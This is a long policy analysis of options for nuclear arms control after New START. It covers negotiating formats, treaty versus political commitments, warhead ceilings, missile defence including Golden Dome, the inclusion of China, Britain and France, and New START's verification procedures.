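By 2021 the two governments were blocking each other over which subjects to negotiate. Russia wanted to settle the scope of negotiations, including missile defence, before it would negotiate on any one part. The United States would not negotiate on missile defence until Russia showed it was willing to discuss non-strategic weapons. The participants in the CSIS dialogue hoped to get past this deadlock with informal talks between mid-level diplomats, who could raise every issue and grievance. The diplomats would then sort the issues into "baskets" and pick some for formal negotiation. One participant warned that the table would collapse if they tried to deal with everything at once.

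The participants did not agree on whether negotiators should start with the greatest danger or with something easier that would build confidence. Some wanted to prioritise a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. Another idea was to use unofficial war games to find out which weapons each side was most likely to misread. The participants also proposed four ways of dividing the issues into tracks, or separate sets of talks. The last column of the table is partly inference, because they mentioned automation in only one of these schemes and AI in none.

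| Scheme | Tracks | Where AI might fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Strategic equation" | Offensive capabilities; defensive capabilities; conventional capabilities | No obvious place |
| By class of weapon | Strategic weapons; non-strategic weapons; cyberattacks, new technologies and space | Third track, as a new technology |
| By technology | One track each for command and cyber risks, hypersonic weapons, space systems and so on | With command risks, or in a track of its own |
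| Weapons, targets and new domains | Nuclear and long-range precision weapons; protection of infrastructure, satellites and command systems; new domains such as cyber defence and automation | Third track, which includes automation |

The "strategic equation" has the advantage of keeping related weapons in the same talks. A state that faces more missile interceptors may want more missiles, and negotiators who deal with both can trade one for the other. Separate tracks for each technology would suit specialists but make such trades harder. AI in nuclear command fits none of the schemes neatly. In the last scheme it would fall under two tracks, because command systems are among the targets to protect and automation is among the new domains.

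The CSIS edition mentions AI only once, in a list with cyber defence and space systems. It suggests codes of conduct, principles and other non-binding arrangements for these subjects, alongside any treaty, because compliance is harder to verify. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but software can be copied and moved, and its owner can change it after the inspectors leave. In their highlights for the PIR Center, Conley and colleagues add that the development of several technologies, including AI, depends more on "modern ethics" than on formal agreements. Neither edition proposes a rule for AI, so the report does not show that American and Russian experts agreed on one.

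The 2021 dialogue was a brief trial of the sorting method, with two working groups instead of three or more tracks. According to Sokov, participants said privately that the two sides had more in common than their official statements implied. This account is second-hand and cannot be checked because the discussions were confidential. The groups also stopped work before their governments had to choose priorities, which is the hardest part of the method.

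Both later forecasts favoured several negotiations at the same time. Albertson argues that New START's fate was partly due to the United States pursuing it first and alone, because the other agreements never followed and the treaty was left vulnerable when relations worsened. He points out that in the last years of the Cold War, negotiators discussed strategic, shorter-range, conventional and space weapons in parallel, in talks that were linked but not entirely dependent on one another. Sokov proposed three groups, on nuclear weapons, on long-range precision weapons, and on missile and satellite defence problems. These come close to the "strategic equation", and he did not list AI as a subject for any of them.

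### Arms control and the war in Ukraine

None of the five principles covers what to do if one side starts a war during talks. Diplomats call protecting arms control from other disputes "compartmentalisation". Since 2022, the main argument about process has been whether this is still possible.

There is a strong precedent for keeping arms control talks separate from other disputes. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) began and ended during the Vietnam War. Sokov argues that the Soviet Union was more involved in that war than the United States was in Ukraine by 2023. The separation was never complete, since Soviet negotiators walked out of nuclear talks in November 1983 and stayed away until January 1985. Sokov dates the decline of the practice to 2014, when the Obama administration responded to Russia's annexation of Crimea in every area of the relationship. Russia later linked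 New START to the wider relationship too.

Another reason he doubts that the old separation can return is that accurate long-range conventional missiles can now achieve some results that once required nuclear weapons. States therefore cannot easily negotiate about one kind of weapon while ignoring the other. If he is right, ending the war would remove only part of the problem, and Ryabkov's complaint after Shenzhen that nuclear risks cannot be considered alone would still apply.

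In *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, a brief for the Deep Cuts Commission of arms control experts, Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025) still want to keep the dialogue as separate as possible from other disputes. They reject the view that agreeing to meet rewards the other side. But they acknowledge that both governments broke with the old practice of separation when Washington suspended the talks in 2022 and Moscow used arms control to try to influence American policy. The Russian scholar Nadezhda Arbatova leans the other way. In her essay for Arbatova and colleagues, she makes reconciliation between Russia and Ukraine the starting point for European security, although she also calls for restoring New START.

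Events during the war support a limited form of compartmentalisation. Russia suspended New START but said it would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement, and both countries have kept their risk reduction centres open. These existing routines require little effort and protect both sides from accidents. For new negotiations, however, political leaders must approve the talks and defend compromises with an enemy, and neither government managed to sustain them.

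Albertson's parallel talks might make it harder to use one treaty as leverage, but they would not help much if a country decided to end cooperation altogether. Sokov interprets the cancellation of the commission's November 2022 meeting as the result of such a decision. He suspects that the Russian leadership had concluded that relations with the West were beyond repair for the foreseeable future, and that the disruption to the commission was a side effect.

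### The case for a treaty and the Senate's two-thirds vote

Participants in the CSIS dialogue doubted that the two countries would ratify one treaty covering everything from cyberattacks to underwater drones, partly because they disagreed about which technologies were destabilising. They nevertheless wanted legally binding agreements with strong verification, above all on the total number of warheads and the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

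Verification is the best argument for a treaty. Fella and colleagues note that treaties define what counts as a breach and often set up a commission to handle complaints. Albertson adds that a treaty gives governments an agreed way to share classified data with an adversary, protects inspectors legally and settles who pays for their visits. A political promise could in theory cover the same points, but officials would find it harder to justify letting a rival's inspectors into missile bases without a legal basis.

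A legally binding agreement can still lack verification. The 1972 SALT I agreement on offensive weapons and the 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty had little or none. Countries can also leave or violate treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restrained American missile defences for three decades before the United States withdrew. Russia violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the United States then left it. Perkovich sees a pattern in which Russia tends to cheat on agreements and the United States tends to withdraw from them.

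The greatest obstacle in Washington is the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. New START received 71. Perkovich considers it inconceivable that 67 senators would now approve any treaty that Russia would accept, because opponents at home can attack politicians who compromise with an adversary. He adds that presidents have usually had to win over military leaders and sceptical senators by promising money for weapons that the treaty does not limit. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the SALT talks were being used to push Congress into heavy extra arms spending.

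Albertson is more hopeful. He believes a coalition could be built by appealing to what different senators already want, such as concentrating on China, protecting the modernisation of American forces or saving money. He would let the Senate help set negotiating aims and promise it access to the record of the talks.

Perkovich's 2024 prediction may also be too gloomy if the president is a Republican. As Perkovich points out, Ronald Reagan was free to compromise with Moscow because he had a hawkish reputation and knew that the Democrats would not seriously oppose him. Trump might have the same advantage, but he has not tested it by putting a treaty before the Senate.

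An executive agreement is easier to approve than a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate. Fella and colleagues point out that the offensive part of SALT I was an executive agreement and needed only a simple majority in both houses of Congress. However, this form brings the House of Representatives into the decision.

Albertson would still begin by proposing a legally binding treaty, but a less ambitious one. He values information more than reductions. If China stayed out, his US-Russian agreement would contain no ceilings, only an exchange of data that each side could compare with its own intelligence. He would also give the treaty's joint commission a wider mandate than New START's, so that officials could discuss missile defence, conventional strike weapons, space and cyber capabilities. They could also raise AI in such a forum, though he did not propose that.

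In 2023 he expected New START to end without a replacement, which has since happened. He also thought that interest in arms control might return only after years of expensive competition had brought little extra security.

### What a political promise can do

Political commitments are quicker to make than treaties, but a 2020 dispute over verification shows their main weakness. The first Trump administration and Russia nearly agreed to freeze the size of their entire nuclear stockpiles. According to Sokov, this was the first time Russia had offered to include its non-deployed warheads. Russia would accept only a political commitment, while the United States insisted on verification. The deal collapsed over this disagreement, and Russia withdrew its offer the following year.

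Fella and colleagues regard non-binding agreements as a useful second best that can keep officials talking and prepare the way for treaties. They also see a risk in relying on non-binding agreements alone. If the wording is vague and nobody can check compliance, each side may accuse the other of cheating and trust may fall further. They therefore recommend timelines and specific actions that others can verify, whether or not an agreement is legally binding.

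Albertson is more sceptical. He argues that Russia and China have dropped non-binding norms whenever it suited them, and that the United States and its allies have done little to punish them. In early 2023, for example, Russia refused to share data on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a set of politically binding measures for conventional forces in Europe.

The record since 2021 gives some support to the advice about being specific. The five-power statement of January 2022 was worded in general terms, and Russia invaded Ukraine soon afterwards. Independent estimates of Russia's forces suggest that it kept its 2023 promise to stay within New START's numerical limits until the treaty expired. Two cases are weak evidence, and the second promise was easy to keep because Russia was already close to the limits. Still, because that promise was numerical, outside experts could at least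 estimate whether Russia had kept it.

Such promises may not lead to anything more. In *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment* (Albertson, 2024), Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, writes that many Western experts expect dialogue to reveal common interests, which then produce political commitments and, later, binding treaties. Roberts does not believe this, because he judges that Moscow and Beijing are unwilling to protect strategic stability as Washington understands it. The 2021 dialogue ended too soon to show whether he is right. His argument is still a reason not to treat the Shenzhen promise as the first step towards a treaty when the three governments have not said what they want from it.

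Perkovich proposes a different use for informal deals. Leaders could secretly agree on matching changes that each side can observe, then reveal the bargain after both have acted, when critics at home would find it harder to attack. His model is the Cuban Missile Crisis, when John F. Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey and only eight other US officials knew of the promise.

This seems to conflict with the CSIS participants' advice to involve Congress early, but the two approaches suit different agreements. A treaty needs the votes of senators, who must feel consulted, whereas a reciprocal withdrawal of missiles may need no vote. Secrecy also makes it hard to know what each side has promised, as the confusion over the reported gentleman's agreement of February 2026 showed.

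### Unilateral steps, multilateral forums and packages

States can also act without a joint text and hope that the other side responds. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992, Washington pledged to withdraw and destroy its short-range ground-launched nuclear weapons based overseas, and Moscow pledged to take non-strategic weapons off its surface ships and multipurpose submarines. The initiatives moved quickly and covered types of weapons that treaties had not. But neither side had a right to inspect the results, and the Cold War was ending, which made leaders more willing to take the risk. In December 2025, Fella and colleagues saw no willingness to take similar steps.

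The CSIS participants had suggested a smaller step, a verifiable promise by each country to go below 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States had 1,420 by September 2022, but it had not promised to stay that low and could add more at any time.

Multilateral agreements restrain more countries than bilateral ones but take longer to negotiate, and they have not proved more durable. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe led to the verified destruction of more than 50,000 pieces of heavy equipment, but Russia stopped implementing it in 2007. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

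Participants in the CSIS dialogue doubted that the five recognised nuclear powers could agree on anything binding, since each has different threats to deter. But they thought the five could jointly declare that a nuclear war must never be fought, and the five did so ten months after the report came out. Sokov considers notifications and similar measures the easiest to extend to more countries, because they leave military forces as they are.

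Governments can use different forms of agreement for different subjects. Sokov proposes several agreements with different legal status, with the strictest accounting reserved for nuclear weapons. Fella and colleagues describe a similar package, with a treaty for deployed strategic arms and political commitments for novel weapons and for technologies such as AI. They are not fully consistent about the novel weapons, because elsewhere they suggest that Russia could accept binding limits on its nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo. For emerging technologies in general, they mention better crisis communications, an agreed glossary and norms such as keeping a human in the loop.

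A package also has a political advantage, since a dispute over AI need not delay a treaty on missiles. Perkovich thinks such a delay would be a mistake, because he expects missiles and other physical weapons to remain a greater threat to each side's nuclear forces than AI or cyber tools, and because they are much easier to count. For technologies that can't be counted, he wants governments to negotiate about behaviour, such as which targets to leave alone.

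## What could a new agreement limit, and who would join it?

Negotiators who start with missiles and warheads, as Perkovich recommends, still have to decide which ones to count. New START counted deployed strategic weapons. Washington now also wants to cover Russia's non-strategic and novel weapons and China's growing arsenal. Moscow wants to cover American missile defences and the British and French arsenals, and no single design meets both sets of demands.

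### Keeping or lowering the old ceilings

In the simplest design, which Putin proposed in 2025, the United States and Russia would each promise to stay within New START's limits. These promises could give them time to negotiate, but they would be a poor permanent replacement for the treaty because they would not provide for inspections or limit anything the treaty left out.

The two sides may not agree on how informal their promises could be. The news site Axios said the rumoured gentleman's agreement of February 2026 would last at least six months. When reporters asked Peskov about it, he replied that an informal extension was hard to imagine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Putin had offered a voluntary arrangement, so Peskov probably meant that an understanding between negotiators was not enough and Trump would have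 to commit publicly.

The Arms Control Association's *Toward a New Nuclear Arms Control Framework Arrangement* (2022) treats the old ceilings as a minimum and recommends lowering the limit on strategic warheads from 1,550 to 1,000. In 2013 the Obama administration concluded that the United States could go up to a third below New START's level without weakening deterrence. Russia has since developed new weapons and China has expanded its arsenal, but the Arms Control Association argues that American weapons have improved too, so the Pentagon can do more with fewer weapons. This is only partly convincing, because a more accurate warhead may replace two aimed at the same target but cannot cover targets in two countries.

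### One ceiling on all warheads

A second design would count every warhead the two countries own toward a ceiling, whether strategic or non-strategic, deployed, stored or retired. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi examine this design in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They calculated that New START then limited about 2,700 missile warheads, less than a quarter of the two countries' combined total.

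The United States would get its first limit on Russia's non-strategic weapons. A separate ceiling for those weapons would not work, because inspectors could not readily tell them from strategic warheads in storage, and because the two countries' non-strategic arsenals differ too much in size for equal numbers to be acceptable. Retired warheads would also have to count, since both countries store them alongside usable ones.

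A treaty covering undeployed warheads would give Moscow a limit on the American reserve. Most undeployed American warheads are strategic and could be put back on missiles, while most of Russia's are non-strategic. Sergey Lavrov said in 2009 that Russia wanted to limit warheads "in warehouses" too, though Russian negotiators did not push for this in the New START talks. Acton and colleagues judge that Russia now has little interest in such a treaty and would want a very significant concession in return, such as limits on missile defence.

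The effects of a ceiling depend on its level. The table applies an illustrative ceiling of 3,500 to current estimates from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Estimated warheads under a ceiling of 3,500 | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Present total, including retired | 5,420 | 5,042 |
| Total cut required | 1,920 | 1,542 |
| Cut met by dismantling retired warheads | 1,020 | 1,342 |
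| Cut from the military stockpile | 900 | 200 |
| Strategic warheads deployed now | 1,796 | 1,670 |
| Left for all other purposes if those stay deployed | 1,704 | 1,830 |

Both countries could keep every strategic warhead they now deploy. Russia would have to choose which 900 warheads to cut. If it cut only non-strategic weapons, it would lose half of them and keep all 2,606 strategic warheads, deployed and stored. If it cut only strategic warheads, it would have 1,706 left, slightly fewer than it deploys today.

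The United States would have an easier choice. Russia has about ten times as many non-strategic weapons, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), which implies an American total of roughly 200. Under a ceiling of 3,500, the United States could therefore have about 3,300 strategic warheads, about 700 more than Russia has. Russia could reasonably object that equal totals would leave the United States with a larger long-range force.

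An overall ceiling would also do little to stop either country from loading more warheads onto its missiles. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists about 2,020 warheads assigned to Russia's land- and submarine-based missiles. Russia could load all of them and still have room under the ceiling for 1,480 others. The Carnegie design therefore assumes that New START or a similar treaty would stay in force and limit deployed weapons separately.

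Dismantling could take longer than the five years that Acton and colleagues suggest giving each country to reach the ceiling. A warhead would stop counting only when technicians had separated its nuclear material from its explosives. Russia would have to dismantle an average of 384 warheads a year to meet the deadline, but the Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia now dismantles between 50 and 200. A ceiling nearer to present totals would be more practical, and Acton and colleagues recommend only modest reductions at first.

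Russia would also complain that equal warhead totals would leave it with fewer usable weapons. Its warheads have shorter service lives than American ones, so more of them are likely to be waiting for dismantlement at any time. The difference would matter only if Russia's dismantlement queue grew much longer than the American one.

A ceiling may also not address what worries NATO most. Western governments fear that Russia might seize territory, for example in the Baltic states, and then threaten a limited nuclear strike to stop NATO from responding. Russia could make that threat with 900 non-strategic warheads as easily as with 1,800. The ceiling would still prevent an increase, and the accompanying declarations would give NATO a better idea of how many weapons Russia had and where it kept them.

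### Trading different weapons against each other

Equal limits are poorly suited to forces that the two countries built for different purposes. Russia relies on non-strategic nuclear weapons because it sees itself as weaker than NATO in conventional forces across Europe as a whole. The United States has only about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe to offer in exchange, so negotiators have looked for other concessions that Russia wants, usually limits on missile defence and conventional long-range missiles.

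In 2022 the Arms Control Association proposed capping American missile interceptors, possibly at the 100 ground-based interceptors that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed after 1974. It argued that 100 was enough to defend against a limited attack by Iran or North Korea, and that a cap would sacrifice little because the interceptors were unreliable. As a simple first step on non-strategic weapons, it suggested that the United States and Russia exchange detailed declarations of their stockpiles, including stored warheads.

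Those two steps alone would be an uneven trade, because the United States would accept a limit while Russia would only provide information. The paper also proposed limits on Russia's new strategic weapons, which would make the trade less uneven. Even so, an American president would probably need at least a freeze on Russia's non-strategic warheads to defend the agreement at home.

Washington offered a smaller trade in January 2022. Russia had long complained about Aegis Ashore, the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland, because it suspected that their launchers could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States offered to discuss ways for Russia to confirm that no Tomahawks were there, if American officials could do similar checks at two Russian missile bases of their choice. The invasion of Ukraine ended the discussion a month later. The offer did not require either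 country to give up a weapon, which made it easier to accept than a cap but limited what it could achieve.

Conventional missiles are harder to separate from nuclear ones. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. After it ended in 2019, Russia proposed a moratorium on deploying such missiles. The Arms Control Association considered the proposal flawed but usable as a starting point. It also listed two narrower options. Rose Gottemoeller had suggested the first, a ban on only the nuclear-armed versions. The second was a ban on deploying nuclear-armed versions in Europe west of the Ural Mountains.

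A European ban would leave the United States free to place missiles in Asia, where it is competing with China. But Russia could keep mobile launchers east of the Urals and drive them back into Europe in a crisis. The Russian proposal is also out of date. Russia has since fired its new intermediate-range Oreshnik missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads and is building a base for it in Belarus, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, a summary of research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

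### Limits on new kinds of weapon

New START did not automatically count new kinds of strategic weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that some experts want a new agreement to count any weapon of strategic range from the start, whether or not it carries a nuclear warhead. This would cover Russia's Burevestnik cruise missile and Poseidon torpedo, as well as future gliders that, unlike Avangard, are not launched on ICBMs.

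*Russian nuclear forces, 2026* lists only 12 Avangard launchers with one warhead each, compared with 540 warheads on Russia's mobile Yars missiles. A limit now would mainly prevent a later build-up, and Russia would not have to give up much of its present force.

Each government would have a reason to resist an automatic clause. The United States is developing hypersonic weapons with conventional warheads only, and a rule based on range alone might count some of them. Negotiators could avoid this by counting only nuclear-armed systems, but they would then need a way to check what a weapon carried. Russia developed its new weapons to get past American missile defences, so it would want those defences limited too, a demand that has become harder to meet since 2025.

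### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a missile defence, later named Golden Dome, for the whole United States. The United States had designed its earlier homeland defence to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. The new plan also aims to stop Russian and Chinese missiles, and it includes interceptors in orbit that would hit a missile soon after launch.

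Missile defences matter more as offensive forces shrink. Suppose Russia had 1,000 warheads left after an American first strike and American defences could stop 100. Russia could still retaliate with 900. If only 200 had survived, the same defences would stop half of them. A Russian planner who expects American defences to grow therefore has a reason to reject low ceilings, keep warheads in reserve and build weapons that fly around the interceptors.

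According to *Reuters*, a Bulgarian report from Fakti.bg based on the news agency's work, Putin's offer to observe New START's limits for a year depended in particular on the United States not building up its missile defences. The United States could not easily have accepted that condition and gone ahead with Golden Dome.

Acton and colleagues, writing before the plan existed, doubted that the United States would ever deploy a useful defence in space. The country would first have to test interceptors from orbit under realistic conditions, and it had struggled to make its ground-based system reliable over two decades of tests. It would then have to put hundreds or thousands of interceptor platforms into orbit, which would take dozens or even hundreds of launches. Rocket launches have become much more frequent since 2021, so putting the platforms into orbit may now be easier. Even if the sceptics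 are right, Russia and China have to plan years ahead and cannot count on the system failing.

For the same reason, Acton and colleagues thought the United States could trade away space-based defences. They proposed a treaty in which China, Russia and the United States would agree not to test or deploy them for 15 years, with extensions of five years at a time. Satellites that detect and track missiles would remain legal. In return, Russia could accept significant limits on its novel weapons, and China could stop producing nuclear material for warheads.

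They acknowledged that the Senate might reject the treaty, but expected fewer politicians to defend a weapon that did not yet exist than one already in service. Golden Dome weakens this argument because the president personally backs the project. In 2022, the Arms Control Association claimed that a cap of 100 interceptors would require no change to current or future American forces, but Golden Dome has made that claim outdated.

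Golden Dome could still increase Washington's bargaining power, since Moscow would presumably concede more to stop a large programme than a hypothetical one. Ronald Reagan's experience is mixed evidence for this. At Reykjavik in 1986, he refused to confine his space-based defence programme to the laboratory, and a sweeping deal with Gorbachev collapsed. They still signed the INF Treaty the following year without settling the dispute.

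### Carnegie's nine measures

Acton and colleagues proposed the ban on defences in space as part of a larger package. They wanted the United States and Russia to begin with a successor to New START that covered only strategic offensive weapons, because they feared that a wider negotiation would take on too many issues and fail. Nine other measures would deal with what the successor left out. The first six in the table would be politically binding and could begin soon, while the last three would be treaties for the longer term.

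| Measure | Parties | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data on sea-launched missiles | US, Russia | Confidential declarations, twice a year, of deployed cruise missiles and conventional gliders |
| Empty warhead stores | US, Russia | Inspections of two to five pairs of sites to show that they hold no warheads |
| Aegis Ashore | US, Russia | Russia measures interceptor speeds; the US promises not to load offensive missiles |
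| Nuclear material | US, China | An end to production for weapons, followed by declarations of stockpiles |
| Launch notifications | US, Russia, China | Advance notice of space launches, missile tests and missile defence tests |
| High-altitude satellites | US, Russia, China | Minimum distances between one country's satellites and another's |
| Space-based missile defence | US, Russia, China | A ban on testing and deployment |
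| Launchers and bombers | US, Russia, China | One equal limit for each country |
| All warheads | US, Russia | One ceiling for every type and location |

Some of these measures would help everyone, but others would mainly meet one country's concern and would have to be part of a trade. Inspections of empty storage sites, for example, would mostly reassure NATO. Western governments do not know whether Russia keeps nuclear warheads in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and in a war they might attack a storage site there that was empty. Russia could use an inspection to show that the site was empty without accepting any limit on its non-strategic weapons. Both governments would have to agree on each site, so either could block an inspection, although frequent refusals would destroy the arrangement.

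The Aegis Ashore measure would do more for Russia. An interceptor's top speed, which it reaches when its motor burns out, helps determine whether it could catch an ICBM. Russia would send a ship to waters near the American test site in Hawaii to measure the top speeds of two types of interceptor. Critics in the United States would probably say that this gave away secrets, but Acton and colleagues argue that knowing the speeds would not meaningfully help Russia defeat the interceptors.

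The limit on launchers and bombers is the most original of the three treaties. It would count missile launchers and bombers, whatever they carried, and leave warheads alone. Each country could have the same number of the following:

- launchers for ground-based missiles with ranges over 475 kilometres;
- launchers for submarine-based ballistic missiles;
- bombers with ranges over 2,000 kilometres.

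The 475-kilometre threshold would avoid an old dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. Washington says the missile can fly well over 500 kilometres and therefore violated the INF Treaty, while Moscow says its range is 480. Its launchers would count in either case, so Russia would not have to admit a violation. The United States would count its Aegis Ashore launchers as if they held cruise missiles. In exchange, Russia and China would agree to leave sea-launched cruise missiles, in which the United States has an advantage, out of the limits.

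The design counts regional missiles, which makes the three countries' totals roughly comparable even though China has a smaller nuclear arsenal. In October 2021, Acton and colleagues counted 986 American launchers and bombers, roughly 1,000 Chinese and more than 800 Russian, though the Chinese and Russian figures are highly uncertain. Each country could decide how to divide its total. If China wanted many more ICBMs, it would have to give up some of the regional missiles that worry American commanders in the Western Pacific.

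American critics would probably say that the treaty preserved China's lead in regional missiles and that the United States should build more before negotiating. Acton and colleagues reply that additional American missiles would be useful only if based on allied territory, where many people would not want them, so Washington would be giving up a build-up it probably couldn't carry out.

The rough equality of 2021 may also have ended. China was then building at least 230 new silos, which would have taken its total above 1,200 launchers unless it retired others. The United States had a few hundred rocket artillery launchers that would count once it tested them with a longer-range missile. The design requires a limit slightly above the largest force, so the limit would now have to be higher.

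The other measures in the package were meant to supplement a treaty on strategic weapons, and New START's expiry has left them without one. Launch notification is the least affected because it does not depend on any limit on weapons numbers. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, and in November 2026 the European Council on Foreign Relations listed a three-way version among the more feasible short-term steps. China has resisted a new commitment, but it voluntarily gave the United States and other countries advance notice of its long-range missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. None of Carnegie's nine measures limits AI.

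### China's place in an agreement

Washington argues that a new agreement should include China because China is building up its arsenal so quickly. The Arms Control Association's 2022 paper gave an estimate of 350 Chinese warheads, and by early 2026 the usual estimate was about 600. Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in February that China was on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030. According to *SAD poziva na novi nuklearni sporazum*, a report by the Montenegrin outlet Mondo, a treaty with only one nuclear power was therefore no longer suitable. Marco Rubio said that Russia was supporting China's expansion and that an agreement that ignored this would leave the United States and its allies less safe.

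Beijing replies that its arsenal is still a fraction of the size of the other two, and the warhead counts support its objection to equal ceilings. A ceiling of 600 warheads for all three countries would cut Russia's military stockpile by 86 per cent and the United States' by 84 per cent. A ceiling of 3,500 would let China increase its arsenal almost sixfold, so neither limit would give all three governments what they want.

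China has reasons besides the size of its arsenal for not joining a new agreement. Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then stopped the talks over American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association. China also appears to aim some of its missiles at India, which could still expand its arsenal under a three-way treaty. Inspections would also be a radical change for China, which has never accepted limits on its missiles or bombers.

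China's own proposal, made in a 2025 policy paper, is that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council adopt its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics consider such a promise unenforceable. Making it would also be difficult for NATO, which has never ruled out using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack.

### Britain and France

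When the United States asks to include China in arms control talks, Russia usually asks to include Britain and France as well. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, said in February 2026 that Russia would in principle join multilateral talks if Britain and France took part. The demand is partly a response to the American one, but it also makes sense on its own, since Russia would face British and French missiles as well as American ones in a war with NATO.

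If Russia insisted on parity with the three allies combined, every British or French warhead would reduce the number the United States could keep, even though Washington does not control those weapons. London and Paris have been reluctant to negotiate outside the existing five-power process because their arsenals are comparatively small, which is much the same argument China makes. Their more immediate worry is that Trump might make concessions over Ukraine to get a nuclear deal, and the European Council on Foreign Relations considers that worry well founded.

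### Agreements without equal warhead ceilings

Several proposals would include the smaller nuclear powers without setting the same warhead limit for every country. In 2022 the Arms Control Association suggested that China, Britain and France declare their total holdings and freeze them while the United States and Russia pursued deeper cuts. Kimball proposed a simpler version in the association's December 2026 editorial. All five countries would freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers while Washington and Moscow negotiated a successor to New START.

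A freeze would give the United States most of what it wants from China without requiring cuts to the American arsenal. China would have to stop halfway through its build-up, with about a seventh of Russia's stockpile, and would presumably ask for firm American and Russian cuts first. Britain and France have also announced increases. The 2022 version addresses these objections better because it ties the freeze to American and Russian reductions.

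The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis points out that China would probably stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. The European Council on Foreign Relations therefore thinks China might voluntarily promise to keep to the limit alongside the United States and Russia. Britain and France could join easily because the limit would hardly constrain them.

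The promise would be attractive because it would require so little, but that is also its main defect. It would not limit warheads, and Russia's largest missiles can each carry ten. The European Council on Foreign Relations warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

Carnegie's proposed halt to the production of nuclear material would restrict China's arsenal less directly. In 2021 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that China did not have enough material to match the American warhead total. If that is still true, a halt would cap China's arsenal without requiring China to reveal where its weapons are. The United States stopped production decades ago and has more material than it needs, so it would give up almost nothing. China would want something in return, and Carnegie suggests a promise not to test or deploy missile defences in space, but Golden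 Dome is also an obstacle to that trade.

### The case against new limits

Some Americans think the United States is better off without treaty limits on its nuclear forces. It accepted New START's limits when it had one nuclear rival of comparable strength, and it may soon have two. If China and Russia acted together, or one of them took advantage of a war with the other, American forces would have to deter both at once. A treaty with Russia alone would restrict the United States while China kept expanding its arsenal. According to SIPRI research summarised by Defence Industry Europe, nuclear advocates in the United States want to respond to China by putting more warheads on existing launchers, reactivating empty ones and adding non-strategic weapons.

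How many more weapons this requires depends on what they are for. If American planners want to be able to destroy China's missiles before launch, they need at least one more warhead for each new silo, or several hundred in total. If they only need to be able to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, they need few extra warheads for new Chinese silos. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 1,370 strategic warheads are already on American missiles and another 300 are at bomber bases. Advocates of expansion would have to show that this force could not deter two countries, which depends on judgements about Russian and Chinese leaders that nobody can test in advance.

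A US build-up would also free Russia to expand its arsenal, a concern Gottemoeller raised in her Senate testimony. Acton and colleagues add that China may speed up its own programme if it sees a growing threat to its nuclear forces. They accept, however, that a limited build-up might make arms control easier, because governments that feel secure are more willing to negotiate.

The concern about China better supports a higher limit than no limit. Washington and Moscow could, for example, agree on 2,000 deployed strategic warheads instead of 1,550, which would give the United States some room to respond to China and still prevent an open-ended race with Russia. Russia would be allowed the same increase, so the United States would have to accept a larger Russian force in exchange for this flexibility. A treaty could also include a withdrawal clause like New START's, in case China's arsenal grew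 faster than expected.

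## How could limits on warheads and missiles be verified?

No verification system can detect every violation, so a government that accepts any of these limits has to decide how much uncertainty about its rival's compliance it can tolerate. An international commission quoted in the preface to Fetter's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (1997) called this decision "a political judgement". Negotiators usually aim for a system that would probably reveal a violation before it became large enough to change the military balance.

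### New START's system

Under New START, both sides did most of their monitoring from a distance, with satellites and other sensors known as "national technical means". Article X barred each side from interfering with the other's systems or hiding weapons from them. Through the treaty's other measures, each side learned what its satellites should find.

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year on the number and location of their missiles, bombers and launchers, including the number of deployed warheads at each base. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as the removal of a missile from its silo. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier that inspectors could check against the exchanged data. Each year the two sides also shared measurements from up to five missile test flights. The Congressional Research Service describes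 these verification measures as cheaper and less complex than those of the 1991 START treaty.

Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check the data. Ten could be to bases with deployed weapons. The other eight were for sites with only non-deployed systems, including places where a side said it had eliminated launchers. GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out the procedure at a missile base:

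1. The inspecting side gives 32 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country.
2. Within four hours of arriving, the team names the base it wants to see, and the host has up to 24 hours to take it there.
3. The host hands over a list showing how many warheads are on each missile at the base.
4. The team chooses one missile. The host covers the warheads, and the inspectors count the bumps under the cover.
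5. If the host says that one of the bumps is a decoy or an instrument, it can ask the inspectors to confirm with a neutron detector that the object is not nuclear.

The inspectors saw inside only one missile per visit, but the host did not know in advance which one they would choose, so any false entry on the list could have been discovered.

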